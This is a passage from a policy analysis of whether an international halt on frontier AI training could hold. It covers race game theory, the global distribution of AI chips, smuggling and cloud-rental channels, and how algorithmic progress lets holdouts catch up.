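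The trust-dilemma payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The paper starts with the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Three consequences follow. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it, at the risk of a great-power war. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be an existential threat to its own maker if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Whoever commanded the system could also overpower domestic institutions, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.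 A lone racer thus wins much less than it appears to, which is why its payoff is 2 and not 12.

A danger to everyone does not always deter a state. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will race. They would hold back if verification cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

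The trust a state needs in order to refrain depends on the payoffs. If *p* is the probability that the other state refrains, a state in the trust dilemma expects a payoff of 10*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Refraining is better once *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On this basis, Katzke and Futerman hold that verification can be far from perfect and that enforcement might hardly be necessary. But if a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would be 50 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the lone racer's payoff approaches 10.

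Katzke and Futerman consider two states, but each additional capable state raises the trust required. Suppose a single racer spoils the benefit for everyone, and a state gives each of the others an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its word. If the payoff to racing alone is 2, the state would refrain alongside nine others, because the roughly 13 per cent chance that all nine comply is high enough. If the payoff is 9, it would refrain alongside at most three others. Free riding is no longer the obstacle in this version, but a large number of capable states can still prevent an agreement.

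### Leaders who doubt the danger

All this assumes that governments believe in the danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They criticise the case for racing on its own terms, so their argument has little force against a leader who wants an ordinary technological advantage and thinks engineers will keep the systems under control.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, racing successfully while a rival refrains is worth 15, and catastrophe is worth 0. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects 13.5 from racing alone and sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 50 per cent expects 7.5 and sees a trust dilemma. Racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint only if the chance of catastrophe is below one third. If these two leaders negotiate, the less worried one will race whatever the other promises, and the more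 worried one, knowing this, will race too.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that racing is dangerous, but think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, so the worst case is not inevitable.

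*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The central variable is how costly each state believes losing control would be. If both states' leaders think catastrophe would be bad enough, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. If they worry too little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of concern, the two may face a trust dilemma, or the leading state may pause while the one behind takes the opportunity to race. This last case matters for the size of a regime because even a front-runner's sincere restraint may fail to restrain a weaker rival.

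They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes an open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a statement by leading researchers and company heads, and polls in which most Americans favoured a pause. This is evidence about the views of researchers and the public, but the model depends on the views of heads of government. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

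In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns a player more in every round, and two players who both choose it earn more per round than two who both play safe. Over a whole race, however, each of two safe players expects a total of 59, while each of two unsafe players expects 68 multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe out the winnings. Both playing unsafe is therefore worse than both playing safe only if the risk of losing the winnings exceeds about 13 per cent, and players who wrongly believe it is lower will see no reason to cooperate.

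Leaders may not need to share an estimate if they can react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can occur in between. The firms care only about their own profits, so pacing doesn't depend on concern for humanity. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, though their model has no third player who could overtake both.

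### How the number of racers changes the risk

If restraint fails, the number of competitors still affects the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

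If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is zero as long as *n* is no greater than *μ*/*e*, and 1 − *μ*/(*en*) beyond that. There is thus a number of competitors up to which everyone takes full precautions. It rises with the importance of skill and falls with hostility. When *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
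|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors raise the chance of disaster in every row, but the effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability. If skill matters much more, with *μ* at 6 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the most helpful way to change the number of teams, and would divide them only in very specific situations.

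These figures suggest that an agreement which removes some competitors without stopping the rest could still reduce the danger, particularly among rivals who are not very hostile. In the strict weakest-link case, such an agreement would bring no benefit. The figures do not show how many states must sign, because in the model no team can decline to build AI, all teams are equally hostile to each other, and the race ends with the first finished system.

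Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know about capabilities than when they know nothing, which seems to count against the inspections that most restraint proposals need. In their model, teams choose a safety level only once, so learning that a rival is close can only give them a reason to choose less safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other as development continues. Secrecy is the greater danger there, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

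## Which countries could train a frontier model

A restraint regime is more likely to succeed if two states can build the forbidden systems than if fifteen can, because large agreements are hard to hold together. Only American and Chinese companies now train models at or near the frontier. At least a dozen other states have their own model developers or host large AI data centres for foreign companies, and several of them could probably reproduce today's best models within about three years.

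### Where the chips are

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so it is natural to count chips first. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A training run at the top of Barnett's range would use about half a per cent of that.

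*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers by performance in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Its data put China at about 40 per cent in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues suspect that this may only reflect poor coverage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has newer figures, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Of the AI compute supplied since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

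The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker on average.

All other countries together received about 18 per cent of the compute, nearly twice China's share. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) estimates that the European Union has less than 5 per cent of the world total, and the Indian news outlet ABP Live reports that India has about 1.6 per cent. Even 1.6 per cent of 20 million is 320,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the top of Barnett's range. By chip count, quite a few countries therefore have enough on their territory for a frontier run, but those chips are spread across many buildings, are already in use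 for other work and often belong to foreign companies.

### Companies and countries

Chips can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and train models for a company from a third. Pilz and colleagues warn that an AI supercomputer's location does not determine who owns it or who can use it, since many rent out their capacity through the cloud. Private owners hold about 85 per cent of AI supercomputers' total performance. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch also notes in *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) that most frontier developers rent the chips they use.

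*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares what each country's companies do in the AI supply chain with what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine of the positions it records, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, and Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither having the companies nor hosting the activity gives a government control on its own.

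The number of companies can therefore be larger or smaller than the number of states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another, but one government could bind all five. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that the United States might control frontier development for a time through domestic regulation, if strict chip controls and very good security preserved its lead. One company can also bring several states into a regime. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to an American company, so the British and American governments both have some power over it. Such companies complicate national rankings too. The writer Dror Poleg charts the training compute of notable models in Epoch's database and divides each multinational model equally among its countries. Even with this division, the United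 States and China account for nearly all the frontier training compute.

### Chips missing from the counts

The largest known uncertainty concerns China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. The difference between the low and high estimates is enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. Epoch's estimates of chip ownership, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), exclude smuggled chips and group all Chinese customers together.

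Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to check the total by independent methods. One added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much computing Chinese users need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that Chinese chips are in use only 20 per cent of the time, and each percentage point of error in that assumption changes the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

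Much of this compute is outside China. In *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent two-fifths of their AI compute, which would be about a million H100-equivalents based on the totals above. If chips are counted by location, these count as Malaysian or American. A new American rule requires a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 800 H100-equivalents, but it does not apply inside the United States.

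Military chip stocks are even harder to estimate. Barnett adds that governments might stockpile chips before a ban to have unmonitored capacity after it. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory because covert data centres may be hard to find. They also warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run. If inspectors had to find every such site, they would need to inspect many more states than the ones that train frontier models today.

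Public supercomputers are a poor guide to hidden capacity. China's LineShine machine in Shenzhen ranked first in June 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), but the usual rankings test high-precision scientific calculation, while AI training mostly uses lower precision.

### The United States and China

The United States has the strongest developers, most of the chips and the largest sites. Liang (2026) reports that only three of the more than sixty giant AI data centres that Epoch tracks, including those under construction, are in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, so Colossus 2 would have over a million.

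China can still train strong models. MUFG, using Epoch's data, counts 62 notable language models from China in 2025, against 104 from the United States. ChinaTalk's demand estimate includes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents. It is less certain whether China could do this using only its own chips. Horinger falls within Barnett's range, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

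### States with their own developers

South Korea had nine notable language models in 2025, the third-highest national total in MUFG's count, compared with six for Europe and two for the United Kingdom. These totals measure activity, and a small specialised model counts as much as a frontier one. Naver, Kakao, Samsung and SK Hynix all run research or computing facilities in South Korea.

France has Mistral, which released its Large 4 model in October 2026 and is the best-known developer outside the two leading countries. In Japan, SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC operate or have announced private clusters. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel have trained their own language models. The United Kingdom has many of the world's leading researchers through DeepMind, but DeepMind's American parent company decides whether to train a frontier model.

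These six states have people who know how to train a large model, and some could gather enough chips. None makes the most advanced AI chips, so they need continued imports to expand.

### States that host data centres for others

The United Arab Emirates is building the most ambitious of these sites. Epoch AI lists a one-gigawatt project for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The Emirati company G42 will build the campus and run it with several American companies. Even if its chips were no more efficient than those at Horinger, which has 170 megawatts of computing power, a gigawatt would support about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Emirates also has its own AI developers, including the makers of the Falcon models.

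Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than $67.5 billion of investment in India's AI and cloud infrastructure, ABP Live reports. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that four South-East Asian countries rank in the world's top eight for chip imports adjusted for GDP: Singapore third, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. Some of those chips went on to China or serve Chinese customers from within those countries. Brazil is setting up large data centres for customers including ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

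Host governments could seize these buildings, but they would get the chips without the engineers, the training software or a reliable supply of spare parts. I would not expect a government without a domestic developer to train a frontier model in a seized data centre within the first year. But a host can also invite a foreign developer that wants to escape restraint at home, so its consent matters more than one would expect from its technical skill.

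### How far behind the others are

Estimates of how far China lags the United States depend on the measure used. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that the best Chinese model in March 2026 scored 2.7 per cent below the best American one on Arena, a site where users vote on the answers they prefer. The Institute for Progress, which also considers training compute, algorithms and data, estimates the American lead at about 6.5 months, close to the seven months Finke uses. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, performed significantly worse than the newest American models on cyber tasks.

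Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. This partly measures China's lag, since Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models. But any state with a few good engineers can run these models, so four months is also roughly how far behind such a state is in using AI. The estimate doesn't show whether that state could train a better model itself.

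For the best models made outside the two leading countries, compute allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress found that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is half that because Chinese laboratories use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage is worth about three and a quarter months. If that relation held more widely, it would give these lags:

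| Developer's training compute, compared with the American leaders | Lag without distillation | Lag if distillation halves it |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| One sixteenth | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 19.5 months | 10 months |
| One 256th | 26 months | 13 months |

Only the second row comes from the Institute for Progress, and the others are extrapolated from it. The United States and China account for nearly all frontier training compute, so a company such as Mistral probably belongs in one of the lower two rows, which would put it between ten months and two years behind.

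### What a lag predicts after the leaders stop

A seven-month lag means that a follower reaches a given level seven months after the leader, while the leader keeps advancing and the follower keeps copying it. If the leaders stopped, the follower might not overtake them in the eighth month. It would have no newer models to distil, and members of the regime may cut off access to existing models and refuse to sell it chips. To go beyond the present frontier, the follower would have to make its own advances.

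Suppose that the forbidden level lies *L* months of progress beyond today's frontier, measured at the leaders' current speed. A follower first needs *g* months to reach the frontier without copying, and then advances at a fraction *s* of the leaders' speed. Its total time *T* is

*T* = *g* + *L*/*s*.

If *L* is 24 months and *g* is 13, a follower that matched the leaders' speed would arrive after 37 months. At half their speed it would take 61 months, just longer than a five-year pause, and at a quarter it would take about nine years. Adding the measured lag of 6.5 months to 24 would give two and a half years. The follower's speed, *s*, therefore matters more than the lag, and no published measurement of lags reveals it.

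A follower's *s* could be higher than its present resources suggest, because it would keep existing open models and published methods and might recruit researchers who had lost their jobs elsewhere. The forbidden level might also be nearer than expected, in which case *L* is small and the outcome depends on the lag after all.

### Three years from now

World AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by 36. If frontier training runs grow as fast, countries outside the United States will find it very hard to keep up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as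 much usable memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. On these projections, the number of states at the frontier will not rise above two and might fall to one.

If a regime halted training at today's level, a different number of countries could train a frontier model, because the frontier would stop moving while other states kept building. If training methods did not improve, a state would still need up to 100,000 chips under one developer's control. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would hold several times that. By 2029, between four and eight states could probably meet the condition: the United States, China, the Emirates and India, along with some of France, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom.

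Better training methods would add many more states. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. All fifteen states named here could probably obtain that many, as could some others. At the fastest rate, one chip would be enough, though that pace is unlikely to last three years, especially if the leading companies had stopped and members restricted research. The number of states a halt has to deal with in 2029 therefore depends more on how well the halt slows algorithmic progress than on who buys chips in the meantime.

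## How development can move to non-members

Restraint can itself help non-members. When members stop training frontier models, some of their chips, researchers, investors and methods may end up in states that never joined. Leakage is the movement of restrained activity, or of the means for it, from members to non-members. It shortens *T*, the time a non-member needs to reach the forbidden level, so a group that is large enough when it signs may later be too small.

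### Measuring leakage

Climate economists use "leakage" to mean emissions that rise abroad because some countries cut theirs. Factories may move to places without a carbon price. Fuel also becomes cheaper when members buy less of it, so outsiders burn more. The leakage rate is the rise in outsiders' emissions caused by the cuts, divided by the size of the cuts. If members cut 100 tons and outsiders emit 15 tons more, but would have emitted 10 of those anyway, the rate is 5 per cent.

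Training compute can replace emissions in this formula, and both mechanisms have counterparts in AI development. A company can move its training run to a non-member country. If members stop buying chips for training but don't limit chip sales, chips become cheaper for non-members.

If one developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, the absolute amount that leaks matters more than the leakage rate, as it does with hidden chips. A rate of 5 per cent would hardly matter if the risks from each developer added up, but just 1 per cent of the AI compute in the United States and China would give a non-member about 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a frontier training run.

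Leakage is the additional AI development that members' restraint causes in non-members. A free rider, by contrast, keeps developing AI as it would have done anyway. Leakage can happen in a state whose government has no AI ambitions, if a foreign company moves there. It can also happen while every member government complies, unlike secret cheating, in which a member breaks its own promise. Leakage and cheating overlap when a member government secretly pays for research in a non-member, which MIRI warns could destroy trust within a coalition.

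No AI restraint regime exists, so nobody has measured leakage from one. The closest evidence comes from US limits on advanced chip sales to China. This evidence is imperfect because the United States withholds those chips while continuing its own AI development, and because Chinese companies have far more money and technical skill than most potential holdouts.

### Smuggled and resold chips

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year.

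The higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but Epoch borrowed much of the second method from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 also starts from the CNAS figure, so the three published totals are not independent.

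As a separate check, Epoch AI compared trade statistics and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch's estimate for 2025 is about three times its estimate for 2024, an increase it attributes partly to tighter rules. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under earlier limits. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in the following three months. The new restriction seems to have caused some of this movement, as the definition of leakage requires.

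Criminal cases show how the chips can be smuggled. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro had a South-East Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a separate case, pursued by the FBI and other agencies in October, that involved false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

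The Super Micro case also shows that inspectors can count servers and still be wrong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were dummies and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also allege that the conspirators used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. One defendant pleaded guilty in November, while a company co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Inspectors for a restraint regime would have to check that chips work, and perhaps that they are the same chips as before.

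The total number of smuggled chips is not a measure of training capacity, because many dealers sell a few hundred at a time and a buyer who wants a large cluster has to assemble it from several sources. Nvidia says this is very difficult, and *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) quotes its spokesman as saying that the company won't support or repair restricted products. But Nvidia has an interest in playing down the problem, and Epoch counts about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro orders alone, though some may never have reached China.

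Legal sales also spread chips, and governments can change their policies on them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US export control agency, replaced a presumption against licences for some chips bound for China with case-by-case review. To prevent leakage, a regime would have to restrict such sales to every non-member. The stock of chips outside the regime would then shrink, because chips wear out and become obsolete.

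### Renting chips in other countries

A non-member can also use chips that never leave a member's territory. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such arrangements by Chinese companies, all legal at the time. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech trained models on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

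Tan notes that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. Tencent's 15,000 chips would be within Barnett's range. Renting therefore matters most when a company can obtain a large block of chips or combine many small blocks.

The American rule that limits how much computing power Chinese companies may rent dates from November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to linked data centres together as well as to individual sites, and to access through intermediaries. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can also come under the rule if their use changes. A restraint regime would need these features, but the rule covers only a restricted group of countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the group contains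 China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. A company from a holdout outside that group would not face the limit.

Enforcement depends largely on data-centre operators knowing their customers. Tan warns that a renter can hide behind shell companies and split a training run among several providers. But a member that discovers such a run can cut off access the same day, which it can't do with a smuggled chip. Remote use may therefore be the easiest channel to close, if members monitor their own data centres closely enough to detect these runs.

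### Researchers who emigrate

If members ban frontier research, some researchers will want to continue it elsewhere. MIRI argues that even a few who move could give a non-member disproportionate capability, because so few people can advance the frontier. This argument rests on incentives and has not yet been tested by a comparable ban on AI research.

The effect would be a higher *s*, a follower's speed of progress relative to today's leaders. In the earlier example, emigrants who raised a follower's speed from a quarter of the leaders' to half would cut its time from about nine years to about five. A few researchers probably couldn't double a country's speed unless it also had enough chips for their experiments.

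MIRI proposes "do-not-assist" duties, under which members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, supervise or equip banned research anywhere, and would arrest people who did. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for non-members to hire. The duties would deter people who want to go home or travel freely much more than those who settle permanently in a country that refuses extradition.

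Barnett argues that top researchers are so few that a government could hardly recruit many of them into a secret programme without being noticed. Members could interview researchers regularly about their work. The interviews would detect departures but not prevent them, and being noticed would not deter a holdout that recruited openly.

### Companies and investment

A company that cannot train a model at home may build a data centre abroad. The necessary investment already crosses borders easily. Tan reports that large American cloud companies are putting more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These companies are not trying to escape restraint, so the figure indicates how much capital could move but does not predict how much would move under a restraint regime.

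Current American rules leave room for development to move to non-members. Companies from most countries now need a licence to import advanced chips into Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but a company with American headquarters is exempt if it files monthly reports. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from China, but it would let American developers avoid a restraint regime by taking their chips to a non-member. Members would therefore have to regulate their companies' activities everywhere.

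Business can also shift to non-members without anyone relocating. MIRI expects companies outside the coalition to undercut members' companies, which bear the costs of compliance and would lobby their governments against joining. It proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-members, which would protect their companies' sales at home but not in the rest of the world.

### Published methods and released models

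Ideas are the hardest thing for members to keep from non-members. A halt can stop new publication, but non-members would still have everything already published, including papers on training methods from member countries.

Some of this published work makes small groups of chips more useful by improving distributed training, in which developers spread one run over many sites connected by the internet. Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods, and cites a project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. If the technique keeps improving, a holdout could combine leaked chips across many sites, even if no single site had a dangerous number. Members could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or look for unusual internet traffic, but Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might avoid detection.

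Released model weights can save a non-member most of the cost of reaching the frontier. A state that downloads a strong open model can fine-tune it or use its outputs to train another. The United States had an export control on the weights of advanced closed models but never enforced it, and a November 2026 rule removed it. A restraint regime would have to create new controls on weights.

Leaked model weights could also do the work of researchers who emigrate. Barnett is most concerned about a model that can automate AI research, because its users could improve algorithms by running it, without a large training run of their own. If such a model leaked before a halt, members could not rely on a shortage of human experts to slow other countries down. A halt is easier to protect against leakage if it comes before members train such a model.

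### How algorithmic progress closes the gap

Suppose a holdout has 1,000 chips. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, they would cost roughly $31 million, which most governments could afford. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and works at 40 per cent of its maximum, the holdout can perform

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year.

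This is already more than the MIRI draft would permit, since the holdout could pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month. It could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. But Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The holdout would need about 40 years to train that model with the same methods.

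Better methods reduce the compute needed. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the holdout can complete the run within a single year once *r*<sup>*t*</sup> = 40, so

*t* = ln 40 / ln *r*.

At a factor of 3 a year, this takes about 3.4 years. At a factor of 60 a year, it takes 11 months. The holdout must then carry out the run, so if it chose the best starting date, it would finish after a little over four years in the first case and about a year and a half in the second.

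The estimate of chip speed is low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100 at nearly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed with the more precise 16-bit numbers. The higher speed would halve the gap, to 20. Doubling the number of chips would also halve the gap. The table shows the number of years until a one-year run would be enough.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 1,000 chips, 16-bit | 1,000 chips, 8-bit | 10,000 chips, 16-bit |
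|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 times | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 60 times | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At the 3-times rate, doubling the holdout's chips shortens its wait by about seven and a half months. Smuggling could therefore shorten the wait considerably, but the rate of progress affects it more than any plausible error in the chip figures.

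### Where the rates come from

Barnett takes the range of 3 to 60 from three works. The lower figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The upper figure comes from a December 2025 blog post by Barnett's MIRI colleague Aaron Scher, who says in the title only that "catch-up" progress "might actually be" that fast.

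Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something a leader has already done. Later developers have an advantage because they know the goal is reachable, can read about the methods and can often train on the leader's outputs. The rate of catch-up progress may be right for a holdout trying to reproduce Grok 4, but it is a poor guide to how fast the holdout could go beyond every existing model, because it would have nothing to copy.

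### What restraint would change

The example assumes that progress continues at its old speed after the members stop. Much of that progress comes from large experiments, because methods that work on a small model often fail on a big one. Most of these experiments take place in the United States and China, and would end if both countries halted. Suppose unused published methods let the holdout progress by a factor of 3 for one more year, and by a factor of 1.5 each year after that. It would then need 7.4 years instead of 3.4.

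This helps only if members limit research as well as training. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research for restraint to last more than a few months.

Matching Grok 4 is also not the same as reaching a forbidden level. The holdout can already download open models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so it wouldn't need to train a Grok 4 to have something comparable. If the forbidden level needed 100 times as much compute as Grok 4, the holdout would have to close a 4,000-fold compute gap, which would take about seven and a half years at the 3-times yearly rate and two years at the 60-times rate.

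The example is also too favourable to the members because it assumes that the holdout's stock stays at 1,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the holdout's stock grew as fast, through smuggling or legal purchases, it would close the original gap in under two years even at the 3-times rate. To prevent leakage, members therefore need to stop new chips from reaching holdouts and also slow the spread of methods. Doing only one would probably not secure a five-year pause.

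### Whether the chance to restrain is closing

Barnett concludes that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He thinks the spread of hardware is difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible, whereas a state that refuses inspections can accept them later. He argues that nobody can say when it will be too late, because researchers don't know how many chips outside monitored sites would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before they train it. He therefore wants governments to act early, with measures such as tracking chips and keeping chip factories in few countries.

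Some of the strongest objections start from facts that Barnett accepts. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, and new chips come from very few factories, so governments could find most of it if they tried. The number of chips in small countries is growing rapidly, but from a low base. Algorithmic progress is harder to contain, but it would slow if members stopped their largest experiments. On this view, the danger increases gradually. Restraint becomes harder and needs more members over time, but there is no particular date when it becomes impossible.

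The lack of a visible point of no return also supports early action less clearly than Barnett suggests. A government could have reasoned the same way in 2023 and could do so again in 2030, so this argument does not show how much to give up now. It better supports precautions that require giving up little than those that require giving up a lot.

Early controls can make later restraint harder. Tan notes that limits on cloud access, like earlier limits on chips, might lead China to build its own chip industry faster and push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. That would spread the means of production that Barnett wants to keep concentrated. For now this risk is modest, because Chinese companies have few chips to export. Tracking chips also carries less of this risk than refusing to sell them, since a buyer who can still get American chips has less reason to look for another supplier.

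## Would the United States and China be enough?

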